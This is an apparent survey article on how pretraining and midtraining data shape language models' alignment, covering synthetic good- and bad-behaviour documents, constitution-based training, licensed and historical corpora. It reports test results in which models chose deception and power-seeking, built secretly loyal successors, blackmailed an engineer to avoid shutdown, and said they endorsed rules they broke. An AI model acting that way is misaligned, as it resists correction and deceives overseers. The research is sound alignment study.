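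For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with text about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other text from the corpus. For two other models, they left the corpus unfiltered and added documents written by language models, such as research papers, news articles and film summaries, which made up about 1% of all tokens. In one set of documents, an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well, often after considering the alternative, while in the other set it behaves badly.

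In the test, each model played the role of an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 scenarios. They wrote none for another 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. Random choice would give 50%.

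| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered out, good behaviour added | 4% | 4% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked best. On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's and showed more signs of traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues suspect this was because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

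All the models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations followed by DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with good examples. This was a weak test of post-training, because its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic and dangerous requests, while the scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking. The model with good examples became slightly worse during post-training, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch.

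After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, although it had started out worse. Tice and colleagues point to the 4chan experiment described in the previous section, where exposure to bad text made a model easier to correct. But the result seems to depend on when the model sees the bad examples. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, near the end of base-model training, the post-trained models were worse than the baseline. Their preliminary results, also from adding bad examples only in midtraining, showed the same pattern. Without the standing instruction, the model made misaligned choices 60% of the time, against 46% for the baseline.

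Good examples worked well even when they were added late in training. A model given half a billion tokens of them in a short extra stage after midtraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given roughly ten times as much text spread over all of training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

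The post-trained model's average score across seven benchmarks fell modestly, from 49% to 45% when the examples ran throughout training and to 47% when they came late. Some individual losses were larger. With examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, so some of this may be chance.

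### Why filtering hurt in one study and helped in the other

Keeping only the safest text made models more likely to comply with harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*, but removing text about AI made models choose better actions in *Alignment Pretraining*. These results are compatible because the filters removed different kinds of text, and doing well on the tests required models to have learned different things.

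A model has to recognise fraud to refuse a request for help with it. If the corpus contains nothing harmful, the model has to learn this almost entirely from the safety examples in post-training. Choosing between two described actions, however, doesn't require much knowledge of how AI systems misbehave. A model without that knowledge has less reason to expect an AI to lie or seize power, so it is more likely to pick the ordinary option. If the task had been to detect a deceptive AI instead, filtering might well have made the models worse at it.

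The filters also differed in how much they changed the rest of the corpus. Keeping only documents rated 0 excludes mildly sensitive material on many subjects, including history and crime. The AI blocklist removed one subject, which the researchers replaced with ordinary web text. The studies also measured their models at different stages of training. The 43.8% came after safety training and then mathematics training, while the 31% came from a base model.

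### How closely the test matched the added text

The fall from 45% to 9% is large partly because the added documents described the same situations as the test. The held-out scenarios reduce this concern but don't remove it, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format and on many of the same topics.

Another experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that added text works much better when it resembles the test. They tried two collections of fiction in midtraining, one of which included *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Both did much worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers concede that the documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. They also note that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may fail to connect a story about a kind AI companion with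 a decision about its own shutdown.

Readers had made the same objection when the preliminary results appeared online. One guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the questions. A member of the team replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how an AI should behave, and promised further work to separate the two explanations. The same reader asked whether the documents would work equally well in later fine-tuning. The team hadn't tested this, but argued that developers want to keep the last stage of training for improving abilities. Readers also asked for a model trained with good examples but no filtering, since the preliminary version had combined the two. The final study includes that model, which scored 9%.

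Some readers objected to the goal itself. One argued that a model trained without any text about AI would lack the context to judge its own actions, and might draw worse lessons from flawed rewards in later training. The researchers agreed that developers shouldn't filter out such text, partly because a model that knew nothing about AI risk would give poor advice about it. Another reader expected the method to hide early signs of misalignment without reducing the real danger, because a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to seek power, regardless of its training data. The experiment can't settle this because its models were too weak to carry out a plan.

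OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effect carries over to a stronger model. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. One copy received the good examples, one the bad, and one neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

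On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and tended to close as reasoning training continued. In chat tests, which included conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception, the model trained with good examples and the one trained with bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained with neither. In tests where the models acted on their own with software tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to a model, which would also help to explain why bad examples sometimes do no harm. The company calls the results preliminary, and they cover one set of documents, added at one stage of training.

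### Documents about a model's own values

Other developers have had better results with documents that explain a set of values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, a model working through a company's email reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the model drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in dramatic stories. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

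Researchers trained base models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI characters. They then gave the models chat training. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries or stay calm in difficult conversations cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

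Stories worked for Anthropic but failed in the experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories narrate a character's reasons as well as its actions, but nobody has tested which difference matters. The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike in OpenAI's experiment. These two results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness and OpenAI's at reasoning.

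The researchers also fine-tuned a model on chats rather than documents, using just 3 million tokens in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. This reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The rate fell only to 19% when they didn't rewrite the assistant's answers to fit the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that the methods' effects add up, and Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

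*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how documents and chats can work together. Example chats show what a model should do, but they fit many possible reasons for doing it. The researchers first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

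The same method reduced harmful actions in tests like Anthropic's from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents alone nor the chats alone came close to this. Here too the documents were fairly similar to the test, because they discussed self-preservation at length and explained why a model should accept its own replacement. With enough fine-tuning on examples that included written-out reasoning, the second Qwen model did about as well without the documents. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples a developer needs, rather than achieve something fine-tuning can't.

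The wording of the documents also mattered. A model that had learned only bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful act. The first Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules cut it to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the approach hard to reproduce in Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. For many weeks, training on these documents brought no benefit and often severely reduced the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't show them in conversation. Many of the documents also repeated the same plot, in which a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. After the team improved the documents and started from a base model instead of a finished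 assistant, midtraining on the documents helped on most of their safety tests, and chat examples helped on all of them.

A study described by the University of Oxford suggests a more limited benefit. Researchers there added text based on Anthropic's constitution to the midtraining of a 120-billion-parameter model. The model did better than a control on familiar and new AI safety questions and blackmailed less often, even after benign fine-tuning. At first it was also better at resolving conflicts between values and withstanding pressure from a user, but those advantages had disappeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

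### Early text, late text and conflicting examples

Most of these developers added their documents late, which takes less compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared early and late additions with each other and with filtering. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The comments average 53 tokens, react to the preceding text in the first person, and cite a written constitution. Some of their 3-billion-parameter models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others only in midtraining. A filtered model never learned from the most harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens.

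Every model trained with comments resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than the filtered model did, even when the comments were added only in midtraining. Models that saw comments from the start also chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, and they ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values. Models with late comments, filtered text or ordinary text ranked learning and creativity highest and showed no such improvement on the dilemmas. Early comments outperformed late ones on the dilemmas by about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

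This conflicts with the finding of Tice and colleagues that late text works nearly as well, possibly because the tests differed. Tice and colleagues used documents that covered the kinds of decision in their test, whereas these dilemmas required a model to apply its values to new cases. The comparison with filtering is weaker because Minder and colleagues gave all the models post-training in the same first-person voice as the comments, which favors models already trained on that voice. The benefit shrank when post-training used a different style.

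Examples that contradict the added text might weaken its effect more than a mismatch in style can. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in a fictional world where a model assigns ships to trade routes. The model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when breaking it would be more profitable. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. In later cases where the fair choice was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

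They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. For two such rules, compliance rose from 19% without the charter documents to 53% with them in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. This seriously limits the method because developers want added text to cover situations for which they have no examples.

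The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of large developers. Still, consistent with OpenAI's results, the documents had much less influence when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning. Some models quoted the charter word for word while reasoning about which ship to send, but then sent the cheapest one.

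## Can enough text be chosen in advance, and how do the models behave?

Documents written to teach good behaviour usually make up a small part of a corpus, and most of the rest is filtered web text. Source-first curation is more ambitious because it would replace the scrape. Developers have built corpora of up to two trillion tokens this way, and models trained on them perform fairly well compared with models trained on similar amounts of web text. The developers have published much less about how these models behave.

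### What archives do that scrapers don't

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, made an early case for choosing first. They place data collection on a scale from "laissez-faire" to "interventionist", with web crawling at one end and curated archives at the other. Machine-learning researchers often start with whatever text is easy to download, while archivists start with a purpose. Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in California, who described four steps:

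1. A mission statement sets out the subjects or groups that the archive exists to document.
2. A collection policy specifies what staff should collect, what they should leave out and where they should search.
3. In appraisal, archivists judge whether a particular set of papers fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what it might be worth to later generations.
4. In processing, staff index the papers and may discard some as private or irrelevant.

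Committees handle the first two steps and professional curators handle the other two. Archivists also record their decisions so later users can find out why something is missing. Some archives let the people they document decide what to share. Mukurtu, a platform for Indigenous communities, lets people upload their own material, describe it in their own terms, mark it as sensitive and control who may circulate it.

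Jo and Gebru apply these ideas to WebText, the corpus of Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2. A 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru propose publishing a mission statement that admits WebText's limits, then building a companion collection of English from people who write little online, such as older people, rural residents and recent immigrants. Staff would record oral histories and borrow from community archives. Jo and Gebru only sketched this collection, so their paper argues for a procedure and offers no evidence about models.

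They acknowledge that such work would be expensive at the scale of machine learning and that selective collecting gives curators a lot of power, but argue that several layers of review spread this power more widely than when one engineer assembles a dataset alone. Professional curators have had narrow interests too. Until social history became popular in the 1960s, archives mainly preserved the papers of governments and elites.

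The 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues added the argument that a corpus can grow too large to document afterwards, leaving nobody able to trace what a model might have picked up from it. They recommended that researchers collect only as much text as they can afford to document. Under that rule, a project's documentation budget would limit the size of its corpus, however much computing power it had.

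### A corpus proposed by communities

BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, tried to put similar ideas into practice. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1.6 terabytes of text that the project assembled for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. The corpus covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants proposed and documented the sources for about 62% of it, many of them at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages.

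Participants' suggestions yielded 614 websites, but only 147 collections of text remained for training. The organisers looked for the sites' pages in Common Crawl's archive, which held nothing from 48 of the sites and no ordinary web pages from another 27. They then cleaned the text and dropped sites with less than two megabytes left. The corpus was also unbalanced across languages, despite the participants' involvement. It contains 1,322 gigabytes of text in its Eurasian group of languages and 0.4 gigabytes in its African group, probably because little digital text existed in the African languages.

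The other 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a filtered web crawl. Laurençon and colleagues say they included it because leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models, which had relied heavily on crawled text. They also say the project lacked about a third of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing budget.

Native speakers set the filters for the crawled text. The organisers asked them to list words typical of pornographic spam, not sexual vocabulary in general, and to miss some spam rather than remove good text. The full set of filters removed 17% of English documents and 49% of Bengali ones. Even after filtering, the crawled English text had more documents with a high proportion of listed words than the proposed sources did, so choosing sources seems to have kept out more of this material than careful filtering did, at least in English.

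Laurençon and colleagues analysed the training text, not the behaviour of the finished model. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) later tested capability, comparing a small version of BLOOM with XGLM, a Meta model of the same size trained on filtered crawl text. BLOOM scored 0.683 on a multilingual grammar test and XGLM scored 0.711. On two tests of common sense, BLOOM was behind by less than 0.01. The models differ in more than their training text, so these results show only that a corpus built largely from chosen sources did not put BLOOM far behind.

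### Selecting by licence

Copyright lawsuits have since encouraged several groups to build corpora from text that anyone may legally reuse. These groups choose their sources first, but they select by legal permission rather than values, so they can include a cruel book whose copyright has expired and exclude a kind one that is still in copyright.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, computer code, court decisions, British parliamentary debates from 1918 onwards, American books published before 1929, and transcripts from about 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels. They left out sources whose licences they couldn't trust, because people often repost other people's work under a licence they have no right to grant. They also searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with Creative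 Commons licences. On many such pages the licence covers only a photograph, so the researchers checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those on which everything was licensed. The support thread from earlier sections would qualify, whatever its posters had written, if its forum had an open licence, as the question-and-answer network StackExchange does.

Common Corpus is larger, at two trillion tokens, and covers more languages. Most of it is in the public domain, including old books and newspapers from European and American libraries. It has little in common with ordinary web corpora. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a widely used filtered crawl, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped.

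KL3M, a corpus of almost entirely government documents, has the strictest rule. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) excluded even Wikipedia, whose licence requires users to credit authors and share adapted text on the same terms. A model can't easily credit the articles behind a particular answer.

These groups disagree about which text meets the standard. Bommarito and colleagues report that they took a cursory look at Common Corpus and found a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material. Kandpal and colleagues refused to use OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because its licence information is unreliable, but Common Corpus relies on OpenAlex for most of its scientific papers. Applying even a legal rule to millions of documents evidently involves a lot of judgement.

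The best evidence on capability comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model beat those trained on Common Corpus, KL3M and another openly licensed corpus on every test. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The Common Pile model was significantly worse than the web-trained models on three tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues point out that one of these three tests depends on knowledge from personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which their corpus mostly lacks. Blogs and hobby forums also show how people treat each other in ordinary life, so the gap might also affect a model's norms, but the tests don't measure that.

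The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on one trillion tokens. It outperformed models of the same size and with the same amount of training on more than half of the tests. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B, although the researchers had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

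Results for Common Corpus are weaker. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on grammar, at 0.797 against 0.799. It scored 0.526 and 0.541 on the two common-sense tests, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593. Guessing would score 0.5 because every question offers two answers. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus alone can support only fairly small models.

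These comparisons measured capability, not toxicity or values. ALEA Institute does advertise "Empirically lower toxicity and bias" on the card for its *kl3m-170m Model*, a small model from the KL3M project. The card also reports a perplexity of 2.3 on legal text and 19.6 on Wikipedia, which shows how specialised the model is. A model that mostly writes like a regulation may score well on a toxicity test because its style is formal, without being any more respectful.

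### Old books and harm filters

A corpus selected by licence contains a lot of old writing, because copyright takes decades to expire. Most of the public-domain texts in Common Corpus date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and some express open contempt for other races and for women. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a filter for harmful content in these texts.

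Existing tools did badly on this material. A classifier made for modern web text gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists have similar problems. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female animal. Scanning errors make classification harder, because a misread word may not resemble anything in the classifier's training data.

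Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 13 historical collections. It scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Most of the text was harmless by this measure. Violence was the most common problem. For each kind of bias, generally less than 5% of passages scored above 0. No more than 3% of passages received the top score on any scale.

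The researchers used these ratings to train Celadon, a much smaller classifier that runs about 40 times as fast. The sum of its five scores determines what happens to a passage.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 | Keep, with a machine-written content warning |
| 7 or more | Send to a language model for rewriting |

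These thresholds are lenient. Because each scale stops at 3, a passage needs points on at least three scales to reach 7. A passage that called for violence against a racial group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and still stay in the corpus with a warning. Arnett and colleagues chose the thresholds because they wanted to preserve the historical character of the text and because public-domain text is too scarce to discard freely.

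It's unclear how well the method works, because the researchers checked Llama's ratings against human ratings of only 15 passages and didn't train a language model on the treated text. But their work shows that choosing sources doesn't remove the need for a harm filter. Kandpal and colleagues also ran toxicity classifiers on the Common Pile. The classifiers were trained on modern online comments, so they may well have misclassified any old books they screened.

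### Textbooks written by models

A developer who can't find enough suitable text can have a model write it. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with a series of small models called phi, aiming to teach skills rather than norms. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a programming model trained on 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" text selected from the web and another billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to common sense and general knowledge, with about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text generated from 20,000 chosen topics.

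The resulting model, phi-1.5, had 1.3 billion parameters. Its corpus contained no human writing except the filtered code, although the researchers put samples of web text into their prompts to make the generated text more varied. They also trained two other models of the same design, one on filtered web text and code alone and one on a mixture of web text, code and synthetic text.

| Test | Web only | phi-1.5 | Mixture |
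|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 41.4% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| School and professional subjects (MMLU) | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |

The synthetic text improved most scores, and adding web text to it helped mainly with programming. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixed model trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on 150 billion. Textbook-style text may also prepare a model especially well for exam-style questions.

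To test for toxicity, the researchers wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke bad completions and graded the answers by hand. They compared phi-1.5 with two larger models trained on web text. None of the three had been through post-training.

| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon 7B | 19 | 50 | 17 |

The counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85, so one answer is missing. Among the prompts each model understood, phi-1.5 failed 42% of the time, Llama 2 74% and Falcon 72%, so phi-1.5's advantage doesn't come from understanding more of the prompts.

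One prompt asked for the first thing that a newly self-aware AI would do. Falcon's answer was that it would try to kill people, starting with those most responsible for its existence. Phi-1.5's answer was that it would try to understand the motives behind its instructions, followed by a short explanation of how people model each other's minds. This difference fits what Tice and colleagues found, that a base model's portrayal of AI depends on its training corpus, but it is a single example that the developers selected.

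Li and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity to the absence of web data. Their hand-graded test can't confirm this because it left out the web-only and mixed models, which would have shown the effect of web text on models of the same design. It compared phi-1.5 with Llama 2 and Falcon, which also differ from it in size, amount of training text and many other ways. Phi-1.5 may also have learned some of an assistant's behavior from the phi-1 textbooks in its corpus, because GPT-3.5 had been through post-training when it wrote them. Phi-1.5 still failed 34 of the prompts despite having almost no direct exposure to web pages, so replacing web data is clearly not enough to make a base model safe.

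### Finding 25 trillion tokens

Openly licensed corpora are still small by current standards. Recent open models usually train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Common Corpus has about 8% as many tokens as Reflection AI used for Beam. Repeating it would help for a while, but earlier research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that the benefit of repetition began to diminish after about four passes. Four passes through Common Corpus would come to eight trillion tokens, a third of Beam's total.

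Held's article describes how Marin, an open project to build language models, assembled its corpus. Marin started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Its catalogue records each dataset's source and licence, as an archive would. Marin chose its datasets in advance, as in source-first curation, but they consist mostly of filtered web scrapes. Most of the tokens come from a few large datasets that other organisations had derived from Common Crawl and similar public archives.

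Marin's corpus and the Common Pile differ in size largely because they use different rules about whose permission counts. Marin accepts a dataset if the dataset's creator licenses it permissively or allows model training. Kandpal and colleagues object that an open licence on a web collection covers the collection as a whole but not the documents in it, whose authors keep their copyright, so they exclude most of the web text that Marin includes.

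Marin gives people who publish data some control over it. It downloads each dataset from the original publisher and doesn't republish copies, so text that a publisher withdraws also disappears from Marin's next download. One code dataset is updated regularly as programmers opt out. But this means nobody can rebuild an earlier corpus exactly. Opting out is also a weaker form of consent than Mukurtu offers, because people have to discover that their work is in a dataset and then ask for its removal.

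After removing 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, the Marin team sorted the documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality. It then trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the resulting 200 groups and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on benchmarks. These predicted scores therefore determine how much of the training data is about religion, politics or family life.

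### Whether large models need chosen text

Mohri and colleagues question whether developers need to select text at all. Most research on filtering asks which text gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They asked instead how good a model each dataset could produce if computation were unlimited. For a dataset *D*, they wanted to find

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of *ℓ*(*D*, *M*, *N*)

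where *M* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of training steps and *ℓ* is the model's loss on other text. In practice, they trained models of many sizes for longer and longer, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of computing power.

One experiment used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter dropped documents without common English words such as "the" and "of", and kept 50% of the tokens. The strictest was the full DataComp-LM pipeline, which kept 2.1%. Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample. But at 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw sample overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions after many passes through the text.

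Mohri and colleagues then added junk to see how much a model could tolerate. Some was random strings of letters, and some was real web pages with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters ended up predicting normal text better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as normal text. At that ratio, the model was still improving when the experiment ended. The researchers suggest that a model can still learn something from a scrambled page, such as that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

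Larger samples needed larger models and more passes before raw text gave better results than filtered text. The researchers repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, then extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM pool. They estimate that training on the whole pool would become better than filtering it at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The estimate assumes that a trend holds for a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain useful for as long as computing power is limited.

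To explain the result, they analyse a much simpler linear model that learns several tasks at once. The inputs for different tasks don't overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. If the model has capacity *r*, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

The σ values, listed from largest to smallest, measure how much each independent component of the tasks contributes, and ρ is the number of components. With σ values of 3, 2 and 1, a model with a capacity of 2 has an extra error of 1, and a model with a capacity of 3 has none. By analogy, a large enough language model could learn from poor text without getting worse at good text, because it would have room to store the two separately.

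None of this shows that unfiltered text is harmless to a model's values. The researchers measured loss mainly on a set of educational web pages, a set of machine-written texts and C4, all of which contain little toxic writing. A model can get better at predicting these collections and also at predicting abuse. If it stores the two separately, as the explanation suggests, it could produce either, depending on the prompt.

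Their results on accuracy don't carry over to values either. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They looked for such text in Common Crawl by matching documents to exam questions, and found that documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. The question of whether a wife should obey her husband has no answer key, and a model trained on everything would learn how often people take each side.

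In the junk experiment, training on scrambled pages did not make the model better at predicting the first word of a document. At that point it had no context to tell whether the page was scrambled, so it had to rely on how common each kind of page was in training. A base model might similarly express the most common attitudes in its training data when a prompt gives few clues about tone, but the study didn't test this.

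The study weakens one argument for strict filters, that poor text always wastes a model's capacity. A developer with enough computing power could loosen a quality filter to keep more dialects and informal writing, with little loss of ability. Whether to leave text out to shape a model's behaviour is a separate decision. Mohri and colleagues didn't test how their models behave, and none went through post-training.

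### The missing comparison

None of these projects trained matched models on a source-first corpus and a filtered scrape and then compared the models' norms or values. Kandpal and colleagues came closest. They trained models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens from either the Common Pile or FineWeb, but tested only the models' knowledge and common sense.

Running toxicity tests on those two models would be an easy first step, but, as with KL3M, the results would be hard to interpret because much of the Common Pile is written in a formal style. A better experiment would match the two corpora for subject and style, for example by comparing approved forums with forum pages from a filtered crawl. It would then give both models the same post-training, ask them about everyday conflicts, and count the insults they produce. The researchers would also have to decide whether to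 run a harm filter on the chosen corpus, as the makers of Common Corpus and the Common Pile both did. If they did, they would need a third model, trained on the chosen corpus without the filter, to separate the effect of choosing sources from the effect of filtering them.

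## Whose values does a chosen corpus carry?

Without a matched comparison, the best evidence on how chosen sources affect a model's norms comes from two cases where people selected text on a clear principle. Historians and AI researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, which leaves out decades of moral change without anyone judging individual documents. Chinese regulators have told developers to test each source against an official list of unacceptable content before collecting from it.

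### Models that stop at a date

Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and that a modern language model has the same hindsight. A model trained only on older text might avoid it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States, so copyright law largely determined which period's norms the model would learn.

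*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the corpus. It also includes proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where ordinary people gave evidence, but Harvard's books supply about 1,350 times as many tokens. Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview", weighted towards American and British publications.

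Excluding everything written after a given date is difficult. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, yet talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that their largest source sometimes dated a journal by its first year, so later volumes got into the corpus. They traced their model's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to one of these volumes. Later social values may have got in the same way. Luo and colleagues warn that these are harder to detect than facts, because a researcher has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

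### What the models say

There is little published evidence on these models' attitudes. The clearest example comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The larger one imitated a demographic study with invented statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province. A toxicity classifier would probably catch the first passage more easily than the second, which contains no insult.

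The prompt named the subject, so this test shows that the models can produce antisemitic text but not how readily they do. Given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that a model trained on classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of historical models' output about empire or punishment, although TypewriterLM's corpus contains parliamentary debates and criminal trials.

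A better test could compare talkie with its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained on the filtered web corpus FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computation. They compared the two models on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, but not on values. Researchers could have both base models complete sentences about a wife's duties or the government of India, then count the attitudes expressed in the completions. Even then, some differences might come from genre or scanning errors rather than the period of the texts. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine scans of old texts as from human transcriptions.

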